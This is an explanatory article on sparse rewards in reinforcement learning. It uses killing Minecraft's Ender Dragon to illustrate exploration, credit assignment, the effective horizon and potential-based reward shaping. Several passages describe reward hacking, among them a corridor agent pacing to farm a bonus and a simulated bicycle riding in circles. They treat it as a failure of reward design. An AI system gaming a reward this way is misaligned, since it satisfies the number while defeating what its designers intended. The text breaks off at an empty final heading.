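# Sparse rewards in open-ended games: the Ender Dragon and the difficulty of designing rewards

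## Minecraft, the Ender Dragon and learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. It tends to work when rewards are frequent but struggles when they are sparse, meaning that the reward is zero at almost every step until some rare event happens. It struggles most when that event requires a long chain of actions, each dependent on the ones before. Killing the Ender Dragon, the final boss of the video game Minecraft, is a task of this kind.

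### From bare hands to the dragon

Minecraft is a sandbox game by the Swedish company Mojang Studios, which released the full version in 2011 and has sold more than 425 million copies. Its world consists of cubic blocks of dirt, stone, wood and ore, which a player can break, carry and place. In survival mode the player starts with nothing, has to eat, and loses health to falls, lava, drowning and the monsters that appear at night and in dark places. A player who dies comes back at a fixed point without their belongings, which stay at the place of death and vanish after five minutes.

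Players start in the Overworld, a landscape of forests, deserts, caves and seas. The dragon lives in another dimension, the End, which players reach by way of a third, an underworld of lava called the Nether.

| Step | What it takes | What it makes possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wooden pickaxe | Wood from trees, a crafting table | Mining stone |
| Stone pickaxe and furnace | Stone | Mining iron ore and smelting it |
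| Bucket, flint and steel, iron tools | Iron, and flint from gravel | Moving lava and water, lighting a portal, fighting |
| Nether portal | At least ten blocks of obsidian, flint and steel | Entering the Nether |
| Blaze rods | Finding a Nether fortress and killing the blazes there | Blaze powder |
| Ender pearls | Killing Endermen, tall creatures that teleport | The other ingredient of an Eye of Ender |
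| Eyes of Ender | One pearl and one blaze powder each | Finding the stronghold and opening its portal |
| End portal | An underground stronghold, an eye in each of twelve frames | Entering the End |
| Healing crystals | Reaching the tops of ten obsidian pillars | Damage to the dragon that lasts |
| Ender Dragon | Weapons, and surviving the fight | The closing credits |

Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, divide the same route more finely and count thirteen dependent steps. The order is slightly flexible. A player can gather pearls and rods in either order, and expert players sometimes skip the crystals by blowing up beds next to the dragon, which damages it faster than the crystals can heal it. Diamonds are optional too, since a player can either mine obsidian with a diamond pickaxe or make it by pouring water over lava with a bucket.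 The rest of the order is nearly fixed. A player needs iron to make a bucket and light the portal, and needs the portal to get blaze rods. Players can also lose progress, since one who drowns with twelve Eyes of Ender has five minutes to get them back.

How long this takes depends on the player. The speedrunning record on a random world was 6 minutes 39 seconds in August 2026, while Faldor and colleagues quote a median of 45 hours for ordinary players. Minecraft updates twenty times a second, so an agent that acts at every update would take about 8,000 actions in a run as short as the record and more than three million in a 45-hour one.

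### Learning from reward, in a corridor

A corridor of five squares, a much smaller problem than Minecraft, can illustrate the basic terms. An agent (the program that acts) starts on square 1 and moves left or right at each step, staying in place if it moves left from square 1. Reaching square 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, which otherwise ends after fifty steps. Each attempt is called an episode. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which is usually a neural network, and training adjusts that network to make actions that led to reward more likely. Training from scratch means starting with a random policy and using no human recordings or pretrained model. A random policy takes about twenty steps on average to reach square 5, so the agent soon reaches the reward by chance and can start learning from it.

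The quantity the agent learns to maximise is the return, which adds up the rewards of an episode and shrinks each one according to how late it comes. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to square 5 arrives on its fourth move and earns 0.9³, about 0.73. If it takes one step back, it needs six moves and earns 0.9⁵, about 0.59. Discounting therefore favors shorter routes, but it also makes distant rewards very small. Even with γ = 0.9999, a reward of 1 that is 200,000 steps ahead adds only about two billionths to the return at the start.

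The 1 at the end of the corridor is an external reward, a number that the environment or the task's designer gives the agent. An agent can also compute an intrinsic reward for itself, such as a small bonus for each new square it enters. The external reward here is sparse. A designer could make it dense by adding 0.1 for every move to the right, which would guide the agent from its first attempts. Researchers call such additions reward shaping.

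In Minecraft, whether a reward is sparse or dense can determine whether an agent learns at all. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MineDojo*, a platform for Minecraft research, trained agents on short tasks involving one kind of animal or monster. Some agents received a reward only on success, while others received a dense reward that the researchers had written by hand, using data from inside the game. Success at milking a cow was 0% with the sparse reward and 63% with the dense one. For shearing a sheep the figures were 0% and 52%, and for killing a zombie 9% and 50%. Agents fighting spiders succeeded 48% of the time even with the sparse reward, and 88% with the dense one, probably because a spider comes to the player and even an unskilled agent wins some of the fights. Each figure averages only three training runs, and for the cow the spread between runs was around 40 percentage points,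 so the exact sizes mean little, though the direction is clear enough. Neither reward got agents to kill an Enderman, the source of the pearls, in more than 0.3% of trials.

### Finding the reward, tracing it, and writing it

The common explanation that a task like killing the dragon is hard "because the reward is sparse" conflates three difficulties that have different remedies.

One difficulty is exploration, which means trying actions whose results are unknown in order to find reward. Random moves are good enough for a corridor of five squares. In a corridor of forty squares, with the same limit of fifty steps, a random policy reaches the end less than once in a million episodes. Until it does, every episode returns zero, so the rewards give no basis for preferring any action over another. In Minecraft, a random policy may well hit a tree, but it will not build a portal frame, light it,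 walk through and find a fortress.

Solving exploration would not solve credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a later reward. Suppose an agent has killed the dragon once, through luck or because somebody guided it. It now has a single reward of 1 and a record of perhaps several hundred thousand actions. Filling a bucket near the beginning was essential and walking around a hill just afterwards wasted time, but both came before the reward, and the agent can't tell from one success which of them mattered. It needs many more successes and failures to compare, each of which takes hours of play.

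The natural response to both problems is to reward progress along the way. This requires reward design, which means writing a reward that matches what the designer wants. The extra 0.1 for each move to the right can backfire. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent that paces between squares 1 and 2 for all fifty steps earns a return of 1.98, while one that walks straight to the end earns 1.36. The pacing agent is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. With γ = 0.9, walking straight earns more, 1.07 to 0.52. A designer who tested this reward at γ = 0.9 and then raised γ to 0.99, hoping to make the agent more patient, would break the reward without changing it.

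Easing one of these difficulties can make another worse. Denser rewards shorten the search and the delay between an action and its reward, but each added reward is another chance to reward the wrong behavior. Rewarding only the dragon's death leaves very little room for that mistake, but the agent has almost no chance of ever earning the reward.

### Open-ended games and the other test beds

Researchers describe Minecraft as open-ended. Fan and colleagues point out that the game has no fixed storyline and no particular reward to maximise, so anyone who wants an agent to learn in it has to invent a reward first. The game also allows a huge range of goals. Fan and colleagues' platform lists more than 3,000 tasks, and for about half of them, such as "build a haunted house with zombie inside", no simple program can check whether the agent has succeeded. Each new game also generates a new world,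 with trees, caves and strongholds in different places, so a memorised sequence of key presses is useless.

Researchers use the label "open-ended" loosely, and several of the games they study under it have a score or a way to win. Four other games are relevant to the Ender Dragon problem, and the oldest of them is not open-ended.

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game from the 1980s in which an explorer collects keys and treasure in a trap-filled temple whose layout never changes. It became the classic test of exploration because methods that did well on other Atari games failed to learn it (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020, *The NetHack Learning Environment*).

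NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987, drawn in text characters, in which the player descends through more than fifty randomly generated levels, retrieves an amulet and escapes with it. *BALROG* (2024), a benchmark that tests language models on games, lists sparse reward, credit assignment, the game's extreme length and its randomness as separate reasons why agents trained from scratch do badly at it. The game's score could serve as a dense reward, but Küttler and colleagues note that expert players can win while keeping their score as low as possible, so a high score isn't necessary for winning. They still recommended the score as a measure of partial progress because they thought reliable winning was out of reach for the foreseeable future. Six years later, on 21 September 2026, the language model GPT-6 Astra won a game on its third attempt, according to *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026).

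Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft that the researcher Danijar Hafner published in 2021. It has 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond, and the agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it reaches each of them in an episode. This is a milestone reward, which an agent receives for reaching each item on a list of intermediate steps for the first time.

Craftax extends Crafter with ideas from NetHack and has nine floors, 65 achievements and a final boss. In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) made it fast enough that a billion steps of training take about an hour on one graphics card. Their first reward gave a flat 1 per achievement. Agents that went down into the dungeons usually died quickly, so they learned to stay out. The researchers then raised the reward for harder achievements to 3, 5 or 8. The problem was a failure of exploration as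 well as of reward design. The highest possible return lay in the dungeons even under the flat reward, but the agents stopped going down before they had learned to survive there.

In 2024, existing methods made little progress on Craftax. By September 2026, Cornelisse had trained a policy from scratch that earned 71% of the maximum return (*Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, 2026). Training took 20 billion steps, or about 127 years of play at the five steps a second that Matthews and colleagues managed when playing by hand.

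### How the dragon became a research goal

Minecraft researchers first pursued an easier goal, mining a diamond, which lies deep underground and requires an iron pickaxe. This was partly because MineRL, the platform used for the early diamond competitions, supported only the Overworld, so agents could not reach the Nether or the End. Fan and colleagues built on MineRL and made both accessible. Their tasks included a special one called "Playthrough", in which the agent starts barehanded in a new world and has to defeat the dragon.

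The researchers gave killing the Ender Dragon its own category, partly because players regard it as beating Minecraft, even though many never try. The task also suits researchers because a program can check the game's state to see whether the dragon is dead. Most of the more ambitious things people do in Minecraft can't be checked this way. The researchers expected the task to take an ordinary human player many days and an agent hundreds of thousands of steps, and they called it one of their moonshot goals.

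The first agents to collect diamonds in Minecraft learned from recordings of human play. A later agent trained from scratch, with rewards for reaching milestones, and *Nature* published that result in April 2025. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia who had worked on the earlier result, then named the Ender Dragon as an even bigger target in Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft*.

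Agents built on language models killed the Ender Dragon in September and October 2026. They planned using existing knowledge of Minecraft, so their success doesn't show how far an agent can get towards killing the dragon by learning from reward.

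## Theory: how long a learner waits for its first reward

An agent rewarded only for killing the dragon learns nothing from that reward until it first kills the dragon. For the most widely used family of training methods, this follows directly from the update formula.

### When every episode returns zero

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy after each batch of episodes, in the direction that would raise its average return. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, write that direction as an average over all the states the policy visits. A training program estimates it from N sampled episodes:

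∇J ≈ (1/N) Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Gₜ

The sum runs over every step t of every episode. J is the policy's average return, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy chooses action aₜ in state sₜ, and Gₜ is the return from step t onwards. The gradient ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to change the network's weights to make that action more likely, and Gₜ scales the change. In the corridor of five squares, an agent that walks straight to the end has a return of 0.73 from its first move, so the gradient for that move is multiplied by 0.73. If no reward follows a move, its gradient is multiplied by 0.

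If all N episodes end without a reward, every Gₜ is 0 and so is the sum. The policy does not change, so the next batch is no more likely to contain a success. In practice, many programs subtract a predicted return from Gₜ to reduce noise, and an untrained predictor is usually a little wrong, so the weights do drift, but the drift is unrelated to killing the dragon. Q-learning, the other main family of methods, has the same problem. It learns to predict the return that follows each action, and if every return in its data is zero, it eventually predicts zero for every action.

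Sampling more episodes has limited benefit, because the gradient can be tiny even when it is calculated exactly. Agarwal and colleagues analysed a chain of n + 2 states with four actions, one of which leads towards a reward at the far end. If the policy picks the right action with a probability below 1/4 in every state, then for long chains the exact gradient is no larger than (1/3)^(n/4), which is less than 10⁻¹¹⁹ for n = 1,000. A policy that is close to optimal also has a tiny gradient, so one can't tell from the gradient alone whether an agent has finished learning or not started.

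A lucky success may not help the learner much. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models, on problems that chain n steps together and reward only a correct final answer. The untrained network gets the answer right about once in d tries, where d measures the size of the problem, so the reward isn't especially rare. But beyond a critical chain length, the gradient is still exponentially small in n because the reward doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones (the credit assignment problem).

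### The combination lock

Theorists usually study the wait for a first reward with an example called the combination lock. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a set of lecture notes, describes it as a chain in which the right action moves the agent one place forward, a wrong one ends its chance of a reward, and only the last place gives a reward.

With n places and A actions at each, a random policy gets the whole sequence right with probability 1/Aⁿ, so it needs about Aⁿ episodes on average. With two actions, ten places take 1,024 episodes, which a computer can run quickly, but fifty places take about 10¹⁵. Any method that doesn't adapt its exploration to what it has seen has to guess all n actions correctly in a single episode.

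Many practical methods come close to this. A common rule, ε-greedy, usually takes the action that currently looks best and otherwise takes a random one. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) shows that Q-learning with this rule can need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with episode length.

### Thirteen steps to the dragon

The same arithmetic applies to larger steps than single key presses. Faldor and colleagues count thirteen dependent steps on the way to the dragon. If an unskilled agent completed each step in 1 in 100 of the episodes in which it had completed the earlier ones, it would complete all thirteen in a single episode with probability (1/100)¹³, or 10⁻²⁶. At a million episodes a second, the average wait for the first kill would be about three trillion years.

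Now suppose the designer rewards each step, and the agent masters a step after being rewarded for it once. It needs about 100 episodes to complete the first step by chance, another 100 for the second, and so on, for a total of about 1,300. The waiting times add up here, whereas in the earlier case the chances multiplied.

The example is idealised, since the 1 in 100 chance is invented and the real steps differ greatly in difficulty. At 1 in 10, the two totals would be 10¹³ and 130, so the gap remains, but its size depends heavily on the guess.

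The assumption that the agent masters a step after one success matters more. If the agent succeeds at each learned step 95% of the time, the total rises from 1,300 episodes to about 1,800. If it succeeds only 50% of the time, the total rises to about 820,000, because the agent seldom gets far enough to practise the later steps. Neural networks also need many successes to learn a step.

Discounting adds a separate problem once the agent has succeeded. The weight Gₜ on an early action is the discounted sum of the rewards that come later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.997, a reward 20,000 steps away keeps 0.997²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁷, of its value. At Minecraft's twenty updates a second, 20,000 steps is less than seventeen minutes of play. The reward loses half its value about every twelve seconds, so the reward for killing the dragon would have practically no effect on how the agent gathers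 wood.

A designer can move γ closer to 1. A γ of about 0.999965 keeps half of the reward's value over 20,000 steps. But this makes returns noisier, because the return after chopping a tree then depends on thousands of later actions, most of which have nothing to do with the tree. The agent needs more episodes to average out that noise. Intermediate rewards avoid this tradeoff because each one is only a short distance ahead.

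### What directed exploration can guarantee

The combination lock is hard only for an agent that guesses blindly. An agent that can tell the places apart and remembers which actions it has tried at each needs at most A episodes per place. With thirteen places and ten actions, that is at most 130 episodes, compared with ten trillion for blind guessing.

Algorithms that explore in this deliberate way have mathematical guarantees. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* that the number of steps their algorithm, E3, needs to reach a near-optimal return grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the size of the environment. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) presents a simpler algorithm with the same kind of guarantee.

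An R-max agent keeps a table of what each action does in each state. Until the agent has tried an action often enough in a state, the table lists that action as giving the highest possible reward. The agent always follows the best plan according to this table. Either the plan earns close to the maximum possible reward, or the agent runs into an entry that was too optimistic and collects the data to correct it. Exploration eventually ends because the table has a limited number of entries to correct.

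Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, bound the number of steps on which R-max does noticeably worse than an optimal policy. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound is

S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, ε is the shortfall that counts as noticeable and γ is the discount factor. It is a very loose bound. With γ = 0.997, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁶ alone comes to about 1.4 × 10¹⁵.

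Other algorithms do something similar by counting. Jin and colleagues add a bonus to the predicted return of each action. The bonus is proportional to √(n³/t), where n is the number of steps in an episode and t is how often the agent has tried that action in that state at that step. An untested action gets a large bonus, which shrinks to a tenth of its original size after 100 tries. Researchers call this an upper confidence bound (UCB) because the prediction plus the bonus is a plausible upper limit on what the action is worth.

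Jin and colleagues measure its performance by regret, the total return that the agent loses over K episodes compared with an optimal policy. They prove that the regret with this bonus is at most √(n⁵SAK), again leaving out constants and logarithms. Because this bound grows with the square root of K, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero as K increases. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) improves the bound to √(n³SAK) and gives a matching lower bound, so any algorithm's worst-case regret must grow with S.

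When the only reward is a 1 at the end, an agent that fails every time has a regret of K. The improved bound therefore guarantees better than total failure only once K exceeds n³SA. For the lock with thirteen places and ten actions, which has fourteen states including the dead end, that is about 308,000 episodes. This is far more than the 130 the lock needs, but far fewer than ten trillion.

The guarantee is useless in Minecraft. Just a hundred blocks of stone near the player, each either mined or not, can be in 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements, which is more than 10³⁰. The bound would already exceed the 10²⁶ episodes needed when acting at random in the thirteen-step example, and a real Minecraft world has vastly more blocks. The agent will practically never see exactly the same state twice, so all its counts would stay at one and the bonuses would not guide its exploration.

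Memory can't help a learner when nothing ever repeats. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves that for any algorithm there is some environment without randomness in which the algorithm needs about Aⁿ/2 episodes. The environment is a tree in which every sequence of actions leads somewhere new and only one sequence earns a reward.

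Instead of counting exact states, practical systems use neural networks that treat similar states alike, and common novelty bonuses rely on this. One such method, described in *PC-PG* (2020), steers the agent towards states its earlier policies rarely reached. It solved a combination lock with ten actions at every length tested, while PPO, a popular policy-gradient algorithm, solved only the shortest, which had two places. The test doesn't isolate the effect of sparse reward, however, because the lock also gave a small penalty for each correct move, which led PPO into the dead ends.

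*Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) reports a neural version of E3 that earned the best possible reward on a randomised lock in most training runs, at every length tested. It earned less than competing methods while exploring, but made up for this later. Both results show that directed exploration can work without a table of states, though a lock is much simpler to represent than a landscape.

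### The effective horizon

Random exploration often works in long games, though it would fail in most of them if the worst case were typical. For the first fifty steps of the Atari game Freeway, for example, the worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ training steps, but PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million. Laidlaw and colleagues set out to explain this gap.

They started from a surprising observation. Suppose an agent takes an action, then acts at random until the episode ends, and averages the return over many attempts. In about two-thirds of the environments they studied, always choosing the action with the highest average was optimal. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of the 104 environments with this property and in only 15 of the 51 without it.

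The researchers turned the observation into an algorithm and then used the algorithm's cost as a measure of difficulty. At the first step of the episode, the algorithm tries every possible sequence of k actions. After each sequence it plays on at random, and it repeats this m times to get an average return. It keeps the first action of the best sequence, moves on to the next step and does the same again. For an episode of n steps this takes

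n² · Aᵏ · m = n² · Aᴴ, where H = k + log_A(m)

steps of play in total. H, for the best choice of k and m, is the effective horizon. It measures roughly how far ahead the agent has to search exhaustively before random play becomes informative enough to guide it. With ten actions, looking one step ahead and averaging 1,000 random attempts gives H = 1 + 3 = 4, whether the episode lasts 20 steps or 200.

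On the combination lock, the effective horizon is about n, which is the worst case. After the right first action, random play succeeds on average once in Aⁿ⁻¹ attempts, so m has to be about that large before the learner can tell that action from the others.

If every correct action earns a reward of 1, H is small and hardly depends on n. Without discounting, H stays small even if the agent receives the total only at the end. A late reward therefore need not be a problem, provided that it is larger for an agent that got more of the sequence right. A reward for the dragon's death is both late and all-or-nothing, and on this analysis the problem is that it is all-or-nothing.

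To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues assembled 155 environments from Atari games, the game collection Procgen and a set of small grid mazes. They limited episodes to between 10 and 200 steps so that a program could list every state, in some cases tens of millions. They then trained PPO and DQN, a form of Q-learning with neural networks, on each environment for five million steps. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117. For each algorithm, the table shows how well three theoretical bounds ranked the solved environments by training time, and how often they correctly predicted whether the algorithm would find an optimal policy.

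| Bound | Rank correlation with training time (PPO / DQN) | Correct predictions of success (PPO / DQN) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst case | 0.24 / 0.15 | 63% / 76% |
| Count-based exploration | 0.26 / 0.31 | 67% / 77% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 / 0.74 | 86% / 86% |

A correlation of about 0.8 is impressive, since the training times of PPO and DQN correlate with each other at 0.77. The 86% accuracy is a little less impressive, because always predicting success would be right for 61% of the environments with PPO and 75% with DQN, and because the researchers chose the cutoff that worked best on the same data.

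The measure was worse at predicting how much extra rewards would speed up training in the grid mazes. Its correlation with the speedup was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, while an older measure reached 0.70 for DQN.

These environments had no randomness, so an agent could solve them by memorising a sequence of actions. A follow-up paper, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), gave each step a 25% chance of repeating the previous action and tested a version of the algorithm adapted to use neural networks. This version solved 69 of the 155 environments, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN, and it never solved one where both of the others had failed. This makes it more plausible that standard methods succeed for the reason the theory gives.

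Later work has mostly extended this idea. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that choosing the action with the highest average reward under random play is optimal when nothing is random in the environment, no two routes lead to the same state, and the only reward is a fixed amount for success at the end. An action has a positive average only if some continuation succeeds, so an agent that keeps choosing the highest average never enters a branch where success is impossible.

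The theorem establishes which action is right, but not how many attempts a learner needs to find out. Its conditions also hold for the combination lock, so meeting them doesn't guarantee that a learner will find a sparse reward quickly. He and colleagues applied their method to mathematics problems, starting from a language model that could already solve some of them, and raised the share solved at the first attempt by 8.2 percentage points over existing methods.

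Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, give an example of how random play can mislead. A runner chooses between a forest path and a ridge. The forest path is slow but always reaches the finish, and is worth 3/4. The ridge leads to a second choice, where one option is a quick finish worth 1 and the other is a fall into a chasm worth 0. A runner who will choose at random on the ridge should expect 1/2 there and take the forest path, although a competent runner should take the ridge. The agents in Craftax that learned to stay out of the dungeons, where the highest returns were, may have done so for a similar reason.

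Karwowski and Douglas propose a measure of this mismatch between an agent's choices and its own later behaviour. In 140 small random environments, its correlation with the effective horizon was only 0.244, so the two are related but far from interchangeable.

Nobody can calculate the effective horizon of Minecraft, because the calculation requires a complete list of the game's states. Laidlaw and colleagues calculated effective horizons for episodes of at most 200 steps, which would last ten seconds in Minecraft at one action per game update. They also compared the algorithms directly on full-length Atari games, with broadly similar results, but those games give points far more often than killing the Ender Dragon would.

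### Structure and prior knowledge

Worst-case bounds have to cover every environment of a given size, including ones designed to be as difficult as possible. Strehl and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be too conservative for practical environments. They point to cases where known structure reduces the required experience exponentially, such as when a state consists of separate parts that affect one another only in limited ways. Minecraft has plenty of such structure. The number of trees left in a forest doesn't affect how lava and water form obsidian, and an agent that has learned to mine stone has learned most of what it needs to mine iron. Laidlaw and colleagues note that the effective horizon also leaves out this kind of generalisation.

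Prior knowledge can also shorten the search. R-max assumes that every untested action yields the maximum reward, but the designer can replace that assumption with a more realistic upper estimate. Strehl and colleagues show that the bound then depends only on actions whose estimates are close to or above the value of the best available action, so the agent can ignore the rest without trying them.

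In the thirteen-step example, the wait for the first reward is just as sensitive to what the learner knows at the start. Human recordings or a written guide to the game could raise its chance of completing each step before it receives any reward. If that chance is 1 in 2 instead of 1 in 100, the learner kills the dragon about once in 8,192 episodes. If it is 9 in 10, the learner kills the dragon about once in four episodes.

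## Theory: which added rewards leave the goal unchanged

In the thirteen-step example, rewarding every step cut the wait for the first dragon kill from 10²⁶ episodes to about 1,300. That calculation assumed that the best policy under the new rewards still kills the dragon, which may not be true. In the corridor of five squares, a bonus of 0.1 for each move to the right made pacing back and forth worth more than reaching the end. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which added rewards can never have this effect.

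### Potential functions

Their method starts with a potential function, written Φ, which assigns a number to every state. The designer can choose any numbers, though it makes sense to give higher ones to states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward on top of the ordinary one:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A move to a clearly higher potential earns a bonus, and a move to a lower one usually costs a penalty.

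In the corridor, suppose squares 1 to 4 have potentials of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and square 5, where the episode ends, has a potential of 0. With γ = 0.99, moving from square 1 to square 2 earns a bonus of 0.099. Moving back earns −0.1, which becomes −0.099 after one step of discounting, so the two bonuses add up to zero. On the straight walk from square 1 to square 5, the first three moves earn small positive bonuses and the last earns −0.3, and the discounted total is again zero. An agent that takes this walk therefore earns 0.97, the same as it would without the bonuses.

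The proof that this always works takes a few lines. If an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the one from the third, and so on. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Only the two ends survive:

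γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential of the final state is zero, this leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the episode started. Every policy's average return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, points out that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal for the same reason. In a task that never ends, γᴺ shrinks to zero, and the result is the same if the potentials are bounded.

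In the other half of the theorem, Ng and colleagues prove that any added reward that doesn't come from a potential may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows something more about the environment. (Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is also harmless.) Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the theory, explains that no other form is safe in every environment, but a particular bonus can still be safe in a particular environment. The theorem therefore doesn't require every useful bonus to come from a potential, though readers sometimes take it that way. For example, the corridor bonus of 0.1 was safe at γ = 0.9 because walking straight to the end remained the best policy.

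### The bicycle that went in circles

The best-known case of a bonus producing the wrong behaviour came a year before the theorem. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal, learning both at the same time. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and was not penalised on the rest.

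A potential based on distance to the goal would have removed the gain from riding in circles, because the agent would have lost about as much reward riding away as it had gained riding closer. Single moves on the circle could still earn a bonus, since, as Bahrpeyma notes, the theorem rules out only a gain in total return from circling.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, reproduced the problem under controlled conditions. They trained PPO agents on two small grid tasks, one requiring the agent to find the gap in a wall and the other the gap in a line of lava. Some agents received a bonus for reducing their straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. By their calculation, stepping back and forth forever would earn about 2.0 in discounted reward, while reaching the goal would earn less than 1. None of the 20 runs with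 this bonus learned its task. Without any bonus, 19 of 20 runs reached at least 10% success. When the researchers put the same distances into the potential-based formula, 17 of 20 runs did so, which suggests that the distances themselves did not cause the failure.

### Milestones in Minecraft

Milestone rewards avoid the bicycle's problem because an agent can't collect the reward for the same milestone twice in an episode. That doesn't establish that a reward of +1 per milestone is safe in the theorem's sense.

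Let Φ(s) be the number of milestones the agent has reached so far in the episode, and set γ = 1 for simplicity. Then F is 1 whenever the agent reaches a new milestone and 0 at every other step until the episode ends, which is the usual milestone reward. But this reward leaves the goal unchanged only under two conditions.

First, the state has to include a record of past milestones. The agent's inventory isn't enough, because an agent that has worn out its pickaxe can have the same inventory as one that never had a pickaxe. In one experiment by Ng and colleagues, the agent crossed a grid and had to pick up numbered flags in order, so they added the flags it had already collected to the state. As Klassen describes, they then estimated the potential from the number of subgoals completed. Ng and colleagues report that potentials based on distance and on subgoals can reduce learning time substantially.

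The second condition is that the potential must be zero wherever an episode ends, even if it ends only because time has run out. Grześ (2017) shows this in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, using a counterexample with two final states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. For any discount factor above about 0.1, the agent does better by going to the second state. Setting the final potential to zero prevents this. It also means that an agent that has collected eight points for milestones loses all eight when the episode ends.

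Designers normally leave out this end correction, which can change the best policy. Suppose policy A collects twelve milestones in every episode, including optional ones such as diamonds, and never fights the dragon. Policy B collects only eight but kills the dragon in half of its episodes. The table shows their average returns under three reward schemes.

| Reward scheme | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- |
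| 1 per milestone, 1 for the dragon | 12 | 8.5 |
| 1 per milestone, 10 for the dragon | 12 | 13 |
| 1 per milestone, 1 for the dragon, milestones taken back at the end | 0 | 0.5 |

B is clearly better if the goal is to kill the dragon, but it scores lower when every reward is 1. A dragon reward of 10 reverses the order because it is above the threshold of 8, but that threshold depends on how often B succeeds. If B killed the dragon in only one episode in twenty, the threshold would be 80. To fix the problem by raising the dragon reward, a designer would therefore need to know in advance how often the agent will succeed. With the end correction, B scores higher for any positive dragon reward and any success rate above zero.

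The conflict arises because the two policies use limited time differently. If one policy could collect all twelve milestones and also kill the dragon every time, it would beat both A and B under all three schemes. So an uncorrected milestone reward isn't always harmful, but it isn't guaranteed to leave the goal unchanged. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, make the same point about bonuses written by language models. A one-time bonus prevents repeated collection, but it can still change which routes the agent prefers.

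When γ is below 1, the exact formula also includes a penalty that a plain +1 lacks. At every step without a new milestone, an agent with m milestones loses (1 − γ)m. With γ = 0.997 and eight milestones, the penalty is 0.024 per step. At twenty steps a second, the agent would lose the value of one milestone about every two seconds.

### What the end correction costs

With the end correction, policy A scores 0, but so does an agent that stands still for the whole episode. Until the first dragon kill, total returns are as uninformative as they were without milestones.

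For γ ≤ 1, the corrected milestones change the return Gₜ to Gₜ − Φ(sₜ). Because Φ(sₜ) is the same for every action the agent could take in state sₜ, subtracting it does not change the average policy gradient. A learner that uses only complete returns therefore gains nothing from corrected milestones, on average, before it has killed the dragon.

Practical methods can still benefit from shaping, because they don't rely only on complete returns. PPO, for example, usually trains a second network to predict returns and gives most weight to the rewards of the next few dozen steps. A milestone's +1 can therefore influence the policy before the predictions account for the agent losing that point later. This benefit is temporary, since Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that once the predictions have fully adjusted, the updates are the same as they would be without shaping.

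The correction can also mislead a learner while its predictions are still poor. If killing the dragon is worth 1 and ends the episode, an agent that has reached eight milestones worth 1 each receives 1 − 8 = −7 for killing it. The agent would have lost the eight points anyway when time ran out, but it has to learn this. A larger dragon reward would hide the problem, and it would be safe here because the correction already preserves the ranking of policies.

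### Shaping as a choice of starting values

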